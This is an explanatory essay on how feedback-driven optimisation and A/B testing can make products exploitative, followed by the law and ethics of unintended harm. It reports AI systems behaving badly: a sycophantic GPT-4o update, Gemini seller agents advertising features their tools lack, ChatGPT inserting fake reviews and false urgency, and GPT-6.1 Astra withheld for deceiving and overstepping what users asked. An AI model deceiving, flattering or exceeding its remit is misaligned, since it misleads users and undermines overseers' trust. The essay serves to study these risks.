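In a trial from February to April 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an older model trained to imitate good examples. The click rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their texts. Advertisers had to select each AI-written text before it ran, so they could still reject a misleading one.

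Jiang and colleagues do not report whether the advertisements became more deceptive, or whether people who clicked were glad they had. The extra clicks could have come from clearer descriptions of useful products or from false urgency. Even the advertisers cared more about purchases than clicks, but purchases were too rare to give a clear training signal, so clicks served as a proxy.

The harm was easier to see in ChatGPT. An update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using, made the chatbot sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

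One likely cause was a new reward that OpenAI had added to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new reward worked against OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, which discourage sycophancy.

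Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

Like the empty bowl of potato chips in Kleinberg's example, the users' ratings recorded what people liked in the moment. A person who enjoys hearing that he is right may be worse off for it a month later. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Google's researchers had similarly found that short tests overstated the value of extra advertisements.

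Accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew before the launch. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, relaying reporting by The New York Times, states that a version called HH won the A/B tests because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic. The launch was close to blind selection if OpenAI's account is right, but closer to selection with knowledge if the Times is right, since managers would then have released the winning version after their own experts had identified its fault. The Decoder adds that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success. That would explain why managers favoured HH, but it does not prove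 that they wanted to flatter users.

### When the shopper is a machine

Feedback can also lead companies to exploit biases that AI shopping agents have and humans don't. Some people now let these agents compare products and choose for them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the list 77% of the time.

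Affonso simulated a market with one platform, six sellers and one shopping agent. The platform decides how to rank the products and which of them get a badge such as "Top Pick", and it earns money when the winning seller has paid for prominence. The sellers decide how much to pay and how heavily to load their descriptions with keywords and persuasive framing. The platform and sellers start with no information about the agent. They try different actions, keep a running estimate of how much each one earns, and increasingly choose those with the highest estimates. Neither the platform nor the sellers are language models, so they can't copy tricks from old advertisements or reason them out, and they learn about the agent only from feedback.

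The shopping agent isn't a language model either. It is a formula that gives each product the score

U = 0.15q − 0.30p + B,

where q is the product's quality, p its price and B the sum of the agent's biases. Affonso based the biases on published tests of real models. First place in the list adds 1.30 to the score and a badge adds 1.20. The agent's chance of choosing a product is proportional to e^U.

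The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, and the worst has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32. Their scores based on quality and price alone differ by only 0.054, so the agent would be about 6% more likely to choose the best than the worst. Moving a product from the middle of the list to the top multiplies its odds against any other product by 3.7, so a seller gains far more by buying first place than by improving the product.

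Affonso ran the market 100 times for 20,000 rounds and measured how well the shopper did by consumer surplus, defined here as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the platform ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

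When only the sellers learned, the shopper was better off. The platform still ranked products by quality, so good products appeared in the positions where persuasive descriptions worked best. The sellers of these products also earned more on each sale (0.34 for the best product, 0.27 for the worst) and had more to spend on persuasion. As a result, the descriptions mostly steered the agent towards good products.

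When the platform could learn too, it learned to give payments more weight in its ranking because this earned it more. Weak products could then buy places near the top, where persuasive descriptions helped them instead. Added together, the two separate effects would have reduced consumer surplus by 17.4%, less than half of the actual fall. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", although the platform and sellers never communicate, and in Nozick's terms it is an equilibrium process.

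The size of the harm depends on the comparison with an honest platform. Affonso's formula implies that an agent with no biases would choose almost at random, because it gives so little weight to quality and price. The shopper's surplus would be about 0.14, less than in the exploited market. In the fair market, the agent's bias towards the top of the list helps the shopper because the best products are there. A better agent would give more weight to the products themselves. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together fell from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points.

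The weakness exploited in this market is the agent's rather than a human instinct, but the shopper bears the loss, and this makes it harder for people to protect themselves. Someone who knows that she eats too many crisps can keep them out of the house, but she may never see the list from which her agent chose. Checking the agent's choices helps only partly. In a version where people independently overruled half of its recommendations, consumer surplus still fell by 15.1%. A popular agent also has the same weaknesses for everyone who uses it, whereas people's own weaknesses vary.

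### Dark patterns that nobody requested

A model can also produce exploitative designs without any feedback from customers. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people use ChatGPT to build web pages for an imaginary shoe shop. Half made a product catalogue, and half made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each then asked ChatGPT twice to improve the page's results, in neutral terms such as "we need to get more people to buy our product". The researchers excluded anyone who suggested a specific design change or used words like "force".

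Fourteen of the 20 first versions had no dark patterns. After the two requests, all 20 pages had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. ChatGPT had added limited-time offers, low-stock notices and fake positive reviews. It came close to a warning only once, when it advised handling a pre-ticked newsletter box carefully "to avoid negative reactions".

Krauß and colleagues used a broad definition of dark patterns. It included discounts, as well as putting the shop's own shoe first or making it stand out, which most shopkeepers would do. Because the shop was imaginary, ChatGPT also had to invent any reviews it included, and some may have been placeholders. But its responses seldom included a note to replace them, and only four of the 20 participants expressed concern about the design. Someone with a real shop could easily have published the page as it was.

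The result varied between models when the researchers gave five participants' prompts to two of ChatGPT's competitors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced between two and six dark patterns per page, and Gemini 1.5 Flash between none and two, partly because it sometimes failed to make the changes it had proposed. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 15 common parts of online shops and found at least one deceptive design in 55.8% of the results. Prompts that stressed business interests, such as increasing sales, made deceptive designs more common.

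No shoppers gave feedback in either study, so the models must have learned these designs earlier. Krauß and colleagues think they came from web pages and marketing advice in the training data, which is probably right, but ChatGPT was not just copying a typical shopping site. A survey they cite estimated that at least 11.1% of 11,000 shopping sites contain dark patterns, so if ChatGPT had copied an average site, most of its final pages might have had none. The request for more sales must have made the difference, perhaps because the model associates such requests with advice on increasing sales.

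ChatGPT also gave reasons for its designs. In one conversation it proposed a countdown timer to "create a fear of missing out", and in another it wrote of "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof". In a human designer's memo, these words would be good evidence that she understood the trick and meant to use it. They are weaker evidence about a language model, which could have copied both the timer and the explanation from marketing guides. A better test, as with human designers, would be whether the model can predict how shoppers will respond to a design that no guide describes.

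Tricks that an AI model copies can come from both deliberate design and market selection. For example, a model that puts a false countdown timer on a shop's page is copying a trick that earlier design and selection produced, even if the shop's owner has never heard of it.

### Toolflation

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether competition is enough to make AI agents deceive when nobody trains them on sales or asks them to exaggerate. In its markets, AI agents sold real data tools to other AI agents. These tools were programs that look up facts, such as the price of a product on Amazon or an Instagram account's follower count. Ten tools competed on each platform. Before the markets opened, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account, so they knew which of 360 questions each tool could answer. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of them and four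 tools could answer none.

Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite its description in up to 300 characters. The agent received an example of the tool's real output, all the current descriptions, and the number of times buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. It was told to get its tool selected more often in the next round and was given no instructions about honesty. Buyer agents then chose a tool from the descriptions alone. The markets ran for 19 rounds of rewriting, with seller agents based on five commercial models.

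With all five models, the descriptions came to promise more than the tools delivered, an effect Tang and colleagues call "toolflation". The effect stayed mild with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across the 16 markets with these models, buyers' success rate never fell by more than seven percentage points, and it rose in 11 of them because a fuller list of features helped buyers find the right tool. As in Affonso's simulation, sellers who competed for attention could make buyers better off.

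Gemini 3.8 Flash was the exception. About half of the features its seller agents advertised did not appear in the example output in their instructions. The descriptions also became so similar that buyers took the first tool on the list 61% to 79% of the time. On Amazon, the share of questions that the chosen tool could answer fell from 89% to about 30%, little better than the 28% expected from choosing at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%.

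One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details, which could not answer any of the 360 questions. Its first descriptions were broadly accurate, and no buyer chose it. From the fourth round, Gemini's seller agent presented it as a tool for collecting product data, using the same opening sentence and list of features as the tools that did collect it. Buyers then chose it up to 53 times a round. Twice the agent went back to describing a database of sellers, and each time no buyer chose the tool until the agent copied its rivals again. The other four models' seller agents still described the tool as a source of sellers' contact details in the final round, and no buyer chose it.

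Alchian's managers, who copy whatever successful firms have in common, behave in much the same way. But unlike El and Zou's models, which had learned from their audience, Gemini was not trained between rounds, and its agents started each round with no memory of earlier ones. They had to work out what was likely to sell from the current descriptions and selection counts. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a model reasoning its way to exploitation, though earlier training must also have mattered, since five models responded so differently to the same instructions.

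When a seller agent claimed a feature its product lacked, its instructions contained evidence that the claim was false. The agent had less evidence of harm, because it never saw the buyers' questions or whether they got answers. A human seller in the same position could be guilty of lying without knowing how much the lie harmed the customer.

Tang and colleagues reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with different instructions to test whether the difference between models depended on the wording of the objective. The table gives averages for the second half of these runs.

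| Instructions to Gemini's seller agents | Questions the chosen tool could answer | False claims per description, judged by the example output |
|---|---|---|
| Be selected more often | 41% | 3.9 |
| Be selected more often, but claim only what the tool returns | 94% | 0.8 |
| Revenue depends entirely on being selected | 30% | 5.4 |

Adding one sentence about honesty to the instructions removed most of the false claims. The agents must therefore have been able to tell which claims the example output supported, but without that sentence they made many unsupported claims anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents made about 0.5 false claims per description whatever the instructions, even when they weren't asked to be honest.

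Instructions don't always work this well. El and Zou's prompts also asked for honesty, yet most kinds of harmful content became more common, perhaps because the training rewarded whatever the audience preferred, true or not. Tang and colleagues mention another experiment from 2026 in which AI merchants were told to beat a rival and claimed features their products lacked, even when they were also told to be honest. A company that wants more sales may also leave out the instruction to be honest.

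### Separating the three sources

The simplest way to measure what a model learned from feedback is to compare it before and after training. In El and Zou's experiment, 26.69% of Qwen's speeches used populist language before the audience had judged any of them, and 30.01% did after rejection fine-tuning. About nine-tenths of the final rate was therefore present before fine-tuning, probably because the training data included real campaign speeches. By contrast, the share of Qwen's posts with invented figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79% after training with text feedback, so about two-thirds of the final rate came from the audience's feedback.

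Copying is harder to separate from reasoning, because models are trained on most of the internet, which includes most sales tricks. Researchers could give simulated buyers a weakness that no marketing guide mentions, such as a preference for descriptions with an even number of words. A model that discovered this weakness from the sales figures and exploited it without further training could not have copied the trick. If it also correctly predicted what the same buyers would do in a new situation, it would have shown the kind of understanding that people often lack about their own products.

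A company could easily combine all three. It might start with a model that already produces countdown timers, ask it for more sales, and train it on whichever pages sell best. An A/B test could then select a false timer that nobody at the company had thought of.

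## Would AI push products further past the point of benefit?

People can write only so many headlines, and testing each one live takes time. Both limits slow exploitation as well as improvement. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove these limits. Their main concern is that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden takeover by machines, but their argument about culture also applies to products.

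Kulveit and colleagues treat stories, songs, beliefs and habits as variants that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit psychological weaknesses. In the past, harmful variants depended on people to spread, and communities that they badly weakened tended to lose out to others. People also had time to develop what the researchers call cultural "antibodies", such as a general awareness of spam or video game addiction.

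AI could produce and test product variants much faster. In their view, A/B tests and recommendation algorithms have already made content more addictive, and AI could find people's weaknesses even more efficiently. They think this could do serious harm even if AI systems were only trying to make content appealing. In their most extreme scenario, AI content becomes a superstimulus far stronger than today's social media and serves the AI systems' own goals. The argument about speed doesn't depend on AI systems having such goals, because blind selection among the variants would be enough to push products further past the point of benefit.

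Kulveit and colleagues present this as a risk but do not measure it. Their argument assumes that AI makes variants cheaper to produce and faster to test, that fewer people will be able to veto the results, and that the metric departs from users' welfare. If the metric matched users' welfare, cheaper variants and faster tests would lead to better products.

### The best of many variants

A simple model shows how much a larger search could matter. Suppose that each variant has a score

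S = B + X,

where B is the benefit it gives users and X is the extra appeal it gets by exploiting a weakness. B and X are independent and follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a variance of ½ each, so S has a variance of 1. The company keeps the variant with the highest score. Suppose also that users' welfare is B − 2X, so a unit of exploitation does twice as much harm as a unit of benefit does good.

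Because B and X vary equally, each contributes half of the winner's score on average. A winner with score s therefore has an expected welfare of s/2 − 2(s/2) = −s/2. If exploitation were less harmful and welfare were B − X/2, the same winner's expected welfare would be s/2 − s/4 = s/4.

| Variants tried | Expected score of the best | Welfare if it is B − 2X | Welfare if it is B − X/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
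| 10 | 1.54 | −0.77 | +0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −1.25 | +0.63 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −1.62 | +0.81 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | −2.19 | +1.10 |

The same search harms users in one case and helps them in the other. In both cases, going from 10 variants to 1,000 only about doubles the effect, and another hundredfold increase adds about 35%. A better metric would matter more than testing more variants. If the company could measure B alone and used it to choose the best of 1,000 variants, expected welfare would be +2.29, even with the more harmful kind of exploitation.

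The result also depends on how the variants differ. If exploitation accounts for less than a third of the variance in scores, the search helps users even when welfare is B − 2X. This may be the normal situation for a new product, when the company still has many useful improvements to find. Once it has found most of them, exploitation may account for more of the remaining differences, and the same tests could start to harm users.

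A large search could be much more powerful if scores have a fat tail. For example, if the chance of a score above s falls in proportion to 1/s³, testing a hundred times as many variants multiplies the best score by about 4.6. If only exploitation (X) has a fat tail, almost all of the winner's score in a very large search will come from exploitation, and users will be worse off even if welfare is B − X/2. A very large search will help users even if welfare is B − 2X when only benefit (B) has a fat tail. The gains from Bing's tests had fat tails, but a company's metrics don't distinguish gains that come from benefit from those that come from exploitation.

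Testing faster could matter more than testing more variants at once, because a company can build each round of tests on the winner of the last. One round of 100 variants raises the expected score by 2.51, while ten rounds of 10 variants raise it by 15.4, as long as each round offers as much variation as the one before. These gains can't continue forever, since exaggeration may reach its most appealing level, as the teddy bear's round head perhaps did, or users may leave. Even so, Kulveit and colleagues are right to worry about speed in particular.

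### Cheaper variants

AI already lets YouTube test many more changes to its recommendations with less engineering work. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini models now work on the algorithm that ranks YouTube's videos. One AI agent proposes changes, writes the code and checks the results against past data. Another picks the most promising changes and tests them on live users. Both agents read a shared journal of everything they have tried. Human engineers manage roughly one to ten experiments a week, each taking one to ten hours of work. The agents run about 100 a week with no engineering time per experiment, and the language models cost about $20,000 over six months.

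The gains from each change were still small. On the page where people watch videos, the largest improvement was 0.06% for YouTube as a whole and 0.21% for the page itself. On average, the agents' improvements did better than 64% of the engineers' recent launches on the YouTube-wide metric. This fits the model, in which many more variants make the winner only somewhat better. But Wang and colleagues also say the team can now launch far more changes than before, and small gains can add up.

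Most of these changes affected how the ranking algorithm learns, so they are weak evidence about whether AI can find new human weaknesses. In the most relevant change, an agent studied records of users' behaviour and then rewrote the definition of success that the algorithm trains on, adding a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site. When engineers write this definition, they choose from about a hundred signals and combinations, including viewing time and survey answers, and can spend months on poor ones. The agent's version beat theirs on the company's metrics. It may have done so by serving users better or by keeping them longer than they wanted, and the published results fit both explanations.

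The model also assumes that every variant is independent, but AI agents tend to repeat themselves. Without an instruction to innovate, YouTube's agents might propose a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11. *AutoRSE* (2026), which evaluates agents that improve recommendation systems, reports that most of their gains come from engineering refinements. Ideas from human experts and recent research helped much more than the agents' own. If 1,000 variants are only 10 ideas with trivial differences, the best of them will score about 1.54 instead of 3.24.

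Even so, the use of such agents is spreading. *AgentX* (2026) reports that its agents run experiments on a working recommendation system faster than any manual process could. *EvoRec* (2026) describes another system that improves itself "without human intervention". In a live A/B test, the system raised revenue by 1.85% and clicks by 1.02%.

### Faster tests

Testing more variants can lead a company to pick a worse one if it has too few users to test them on. Suppose a company has enough users to compare 10 variants with a random error whose variance is 0.1, a tenth of the real variance between variants. If it spreads the same users over 1,000 variants, each variant gets a hundredth as many users and the error variance rises to 10. The apparent winner's expected true score is m/√(1 + v), where m is the score in the table and v is the error variance. This score falls from 1.47 with 10 variants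 to 0.98 with 1,000.

Simulated users could ease this shortage. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Łajewska, 2026) notes that a live test typically takes weeks, and uses AI agents modelled on real users' behaviour to predict the results of 40 past tests. *SimGym* (2026) describes AI shoppers that browse two versions of an online shop, and reports that they can reliably predict which one real customers will prefer.

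A simulation doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful. If its scores correlate at 0.5 with the real ones, choosing the best of 1,000 variants by simulation gives an expected score of 0.5 × 3.24, or 1.62. That is slightly better than choosing the best of 10 variants with a perfect test.

But these simulations predict clicks, subscriptions and purchases. They can't speed up the discovery of a harm that appears only after months, unless someone has already measured that harm in real people. Wang and colleagues say that evidence of users' satisfaction at YouTube takes days or weeks to arrive, so the agents first screen candidates with quicker substitutes, such as how well the algorithm predicts which videos people will watch for a long time. AI may therefore help companies find what appeals to people much faster without speeding up the discovery of harm nearly as much.

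If people's "antibodies", their growing wariness, develop at the same pace as before, even a moderate increase in the speed of testing could overwhelm them. Suppose each round of tests adds 0.77 units of exploitation, as the best of 10 variants does in the model, and wariness removes 5 units a year (an invented figure). Five rounds a year would add 3.9 units, which is less than wariness removes, but fifty rounds would add 38.5.

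### Fewer vetoes

Engineers at YouTube still give the agents a research idea at the start and review the metrics at the end. In between, the agents decide which changes to try on live users, but they have to keep certain metrics within set limits. If none of the metrics measures regret or lost sleep, a reviewer who sees only good figures has little reason to object.

Companies can also refuse to release a whole model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help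 (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so withholding it was probably expensive.

The decision suggests that a company can veto a release even under competition. OpenAI stopped this model during a month when it was releasing others very quickly. In contrast, in 2025 it launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts.

However, GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were deception and overreach, not excessive appeal. Customers who give an AI system access to their work have good reason to dislike both faults, so safety and commercial interest partly coincided here. It would be harder to veto a model whose only fault was that people enjoyed it too much. A company can also give a major release far more attention than it can give each of 100 experiments a week.

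### When users approve of harmful answers

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. In some, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

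In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's words and regretted it, but still above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that selected for thumbs-up ratings could therefore favour this kind of harm, at least until users noticed it.

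Sharma and colleagues also ran a real version of the best-of-many search. They wrote 360 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model, trained to predict which answers are better, then picked the best from a growing number of candidates. The share of harmful answers among its picks hardly changed as the number of candidates grew, though it should have risen if the model's scores rewarded this kind of harm.

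This preference model's training had rewarded honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why a larger search did not make things worse. But the larger search did not improve things either, so the preference model was not a reliable safeguard. Sharma and colleagues did not run the same search using raw thumbs-up ratings, which might have given a worse result.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

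Even if a company finds an effective way to influence people, it may get few chances to use it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

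The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be due to chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was probably real but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

One reason was that the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of participants with the covert version had seen it mention the subject. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40% of participants with the covert version still never saw a mention. The mentions were also weak, with a typical covert conversation containing 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in a typical open one. Participants whose earlier conversations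 had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but they were no more persuaded.

Users given the covert version also rated the chatbot as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as the others during the experiment. A company that selected for return visits would therefore tend to remove this kind of persuasion.

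The experiment is better evidence against fears of hidden propaganda than against fears of overshoot, because the chatbot was trying to change people's minds, while a product that overshoots gives people more of what they already respond to. A chatbot can flatter people without waiting for them to mention economics, and flattery may make them more likely to come back. Velez and colleagues also used a single set of instructions, which they had refined in advance, and did not train the chatbot on what worked. A company that tested thousands of approaches might find a stronger one.

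### When only the model knows why

AI makes design harder to tell apart from blind selection, because an understanding of a product no longer has to be in somebody's head. YouTube's agents have to include a short explanation of why each change they propose might be useful. An agent might propose showing longer videos after midnight because tired people find it harder to stop watching. If the change won its test and an engineer approved it after looking only at the viewing figures, the system's records would contain a correct account of how the product exploits tired people, but nobody at the company would have read it.

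The people in this example selected the change blindly, but a model had predicted that it would work and why, so the change did not come from random variation. Asking the employees what they understood would not reveal this prediction, so investigators would also need to read and test the model's explanations.

The same ability could help people understand what their tests are selecting. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2026) developed a method for this in *Why it Works*, using the Upworthy headlines. When they trained a language model in the usual way, on the test results alone, the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" rose from 0.7% to 43.7%, according to the abstract of *From What Works to Why It Works*. The model had picked up a feature of some winning headlines and used it far more than Upworthy ever had. In *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*, a set of slides on the same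 research, Sudhir (2026) says that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common.

The researchers then used a language model to generate explanations for why one headline had beaten another, such as that readers respond to a main character or to details that matter to them. Many of these explanations will be wrong because many of the wins are flukes. In one pair from Sudhir's slides, one headline got 19 clicks from 3,017 views and the other got 26 from 2,974. He attributes the 38% higher click rate to the wording, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The researchers therefore kept an explanation only if it improved the headlines the model wrote across the whole set of training data.

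Training with these explanations produced less clickbait and exaggeration than ordinary training, which taught the model only which headlines won, although the researchers had not targeted either problem directly. Human judges preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time, compared with 31.5% for those from ordinary training. Penalising clickbait directly, or using human experts' explanations instead, did not improve the headlines on every measure the researchers used.

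Better explanations could also help someone who wanted to exploit readers. One of the method's examples is the "curiosity gap", which makes people click by withholding something they want to know, and clickbait relies on it heavily. An explanation can improve headlines without being true, much as people in Derex's experiment improved their wheels while holding incomplete theories about them. The judges compared only headlines, so their preferences don't show whether readers would have been glad they clicked.

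## Who is responsible when no one intended the harm?

Suppose the maker of a free video app tests forty versions of a message about new episodes. It keeps the version that brings the most people back, which happens to arrive at half past eleven at night, and some teenagers now lose an hour's sleep. No one at the company wanted this, but they may still be to blame. Lawyers treat people differently depending on whether they knew about the harm, suspected it or never thought about it.

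### Grades of fault

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state criminal laws, distinguishes four states of mind. People act purposely if they want the result, and knowingly if they are practically certain of it. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they fail to notice such a risk when they should have. Civil courts draw similar distinctions, but in some cases they impose strict liability, which makes people pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

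| Grade | What happened at the video company |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A manager wanted a message that tired teenagers could not resist, and chose this one for that reason |
| Knowledge | A survey showed that the message was costing teenagers sleep, and managers kept it for the extra viewing |
| Recklessness | An analyst warned that late messages might well disturb sleep, and managers sent them without checking |
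| Negligence | Nobody thought about sleep, although a careful company would have |
| No fault | The company checked for harm as well as anyone could expect and found none |

The message and the lost sleep are the same in every row. Even the manager in the first row may not have wanted to harm the teenagers, since she aimed to profit from their tiredness, not to cause it. She could have exploited them purposely but harmed them only recklessly. None of the grades depends on whether she understood why the message worked.

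A company that selects blindly belongs in one of the last two rows, depending on whether it should have checked. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < PL,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss.

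Suppose the video company releases 1,000 changes a year, one in 200 does $2 million of harm, and a proper study of one change costs $40,000. The expected harm from each change is $10,000, so by Hand's formula the company doesn't have to study it. The same is true of every change, yet together they do an expected $10 million of harm a year. The company could instead keep a group of users who receive none of the year's changes and compare their sleep with everyone else's. If this cost $500,000 and let the company prevent half the harm, failing to do it would be clearly negligent. A judge who considered only the late-night message could easily miss this negligence.

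Managers who avoid learning about a harm can sometimes still be treated as knowing about it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that people count as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. That test might cover a company that cancels its sleep surveys after one bad result, but not one that never thought of running a survey.

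### Manipulation by accident

Philosophers disagree about whether a company can manipulate people without meaning to. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulating people means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Their definition fits ordinary usage. If a broken vent blows the smell of a bakery into the street, passers-by may buy bread they didn't plan to buy, but nobody has manipulated them. By this definition, the video company manipulated the teenagers only if somebody there meant to exploit their tiredness.

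Michael Klenk (2022) disagrees. In an article subtitled *Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, he argues that manipulators want people to do something and don't care whether their method gives those people a reason to do it. A good doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking chooses facts that bear on the decision. The video company doesn't care whether a message informs its users or preys on their tiredness, as long as they come back. Klenk's account doesn't require an aim to exploit people, but it does require an aim to influence them, so the baker with the broken vent is still innocent.

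One objection to Klenk's account is that it counts too many people as manipulators. The winning message may say only that a new episode is available, which is true and something many users want to know. If choosing that message only because it brings users back is manipulation, so is most advertising. Klenk's account still seems more useful for products that companies develop through testing, because it identifies something managers can change. They can stop being careless by finding out why variants win and rejecting those that win for bad reasons.

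The business ethicists Vikram Bhargava and Manuel Velasquez (2021) argue that addicting people to social media harms them without justification. They also argue that it is demeaning, because users supply the data that companies use to addict them. They call it exploitative as well, because the internet plays such a large and legitimate part in people's lives that few can avoid it the way a former smoker can avoid tobacco.

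The harm in this argument doesn't depend on anyone's aims. An A/B test uses people's data against them even if no employee looks at the data. The dispute over whether this is demeaning when nobody holds users in contempt is much the same as the one over manipulation. The argument also depends on how common addiction is. Studies that Bhargava and Velasquez cite used different questionnaires and found social media addiction in 8.6% of young Peruvians, 12% of Chinese college students and 36.9% of Indian students. A questionnaire that counts more than a third of students as addicts is probably measuring something milder than what happened to Mollie in Las Vegas.

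### Responsibility without blame

If every app maker sends late-night messages because its rivals do, blaming one of them may seem arbitrary. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young considered this kind of problem in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her apartment and can't afford another near her work. The landlords and agents she deals with obey the law and treat her decently, yet she faces homelessness.

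Young thought that everyone whose ordinary actions contribute to such an outcome shares a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility concerns the future and does not imply blame. It is greater for people who have more power over the process, benefit more from it, or can more easily organise to change it. For the video app, it would extend to advertisers who pay for viewing time, investors who reward growth and, to a lesser degree, even users. Joint action also suits a competitive market, as in Meta's settlement, where some terms become stricter if rivals accept similar limits.

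Critics object that this spreads responsibility so thinly that nobody feels it. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made a related criticism in her foreword to Young's book, arguing that people who have a responsibility to act and fail to do so year after year eventually deserve blame. This seems right, and it fits companies well, because managers who had no reason to suspect a harm last year may have good reason to investigate it now.

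The objection is also weaker for social media than for housing. A few companies choose what their platforms measure, so by Young's standard of power they have far more responsibility than anyone who watches a video. Young meant her account to supplement ordinary blame, not to excuse identifiable wrongdoers.

### Laws about aims and laws about effects

Under some laws, liability depends on what a company was trying to do. *AB 316*, a California Assembly legislative analysis, says that state law makes people liable for deceit if they wilfully deceive others "with intent to induce them to detrimentally alter their position". Punitive damages in California require at least conscious disregard of others' rights or safety, as in the 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube. To win them from a company, a plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing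 or approved it. The analyst's warning about sleep may not be enough if it never reached anyone senior.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. This would cover a "Sponsored" label that shrank through blind testing until few people noticed it. But deception law is about false beliefs, so it would not cover a message sent at 11:30 at night that truthfully announces a new episode.

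California's privacy regulations on dark patterns come closest to drawing the distinctions in this debate. An interface counts as a dark pattern if it substantially impairs users' choices. The company's intent is a factor but is not decisive. An interface may still be a dark pattern if the company didn't intend the effect but learned of it and left the interface unchanged. Deliberate ignorance can also count against the company. The regulations therefore cover selection with knowledge, but they apply to choices about personal data, not to how long people watch videos.

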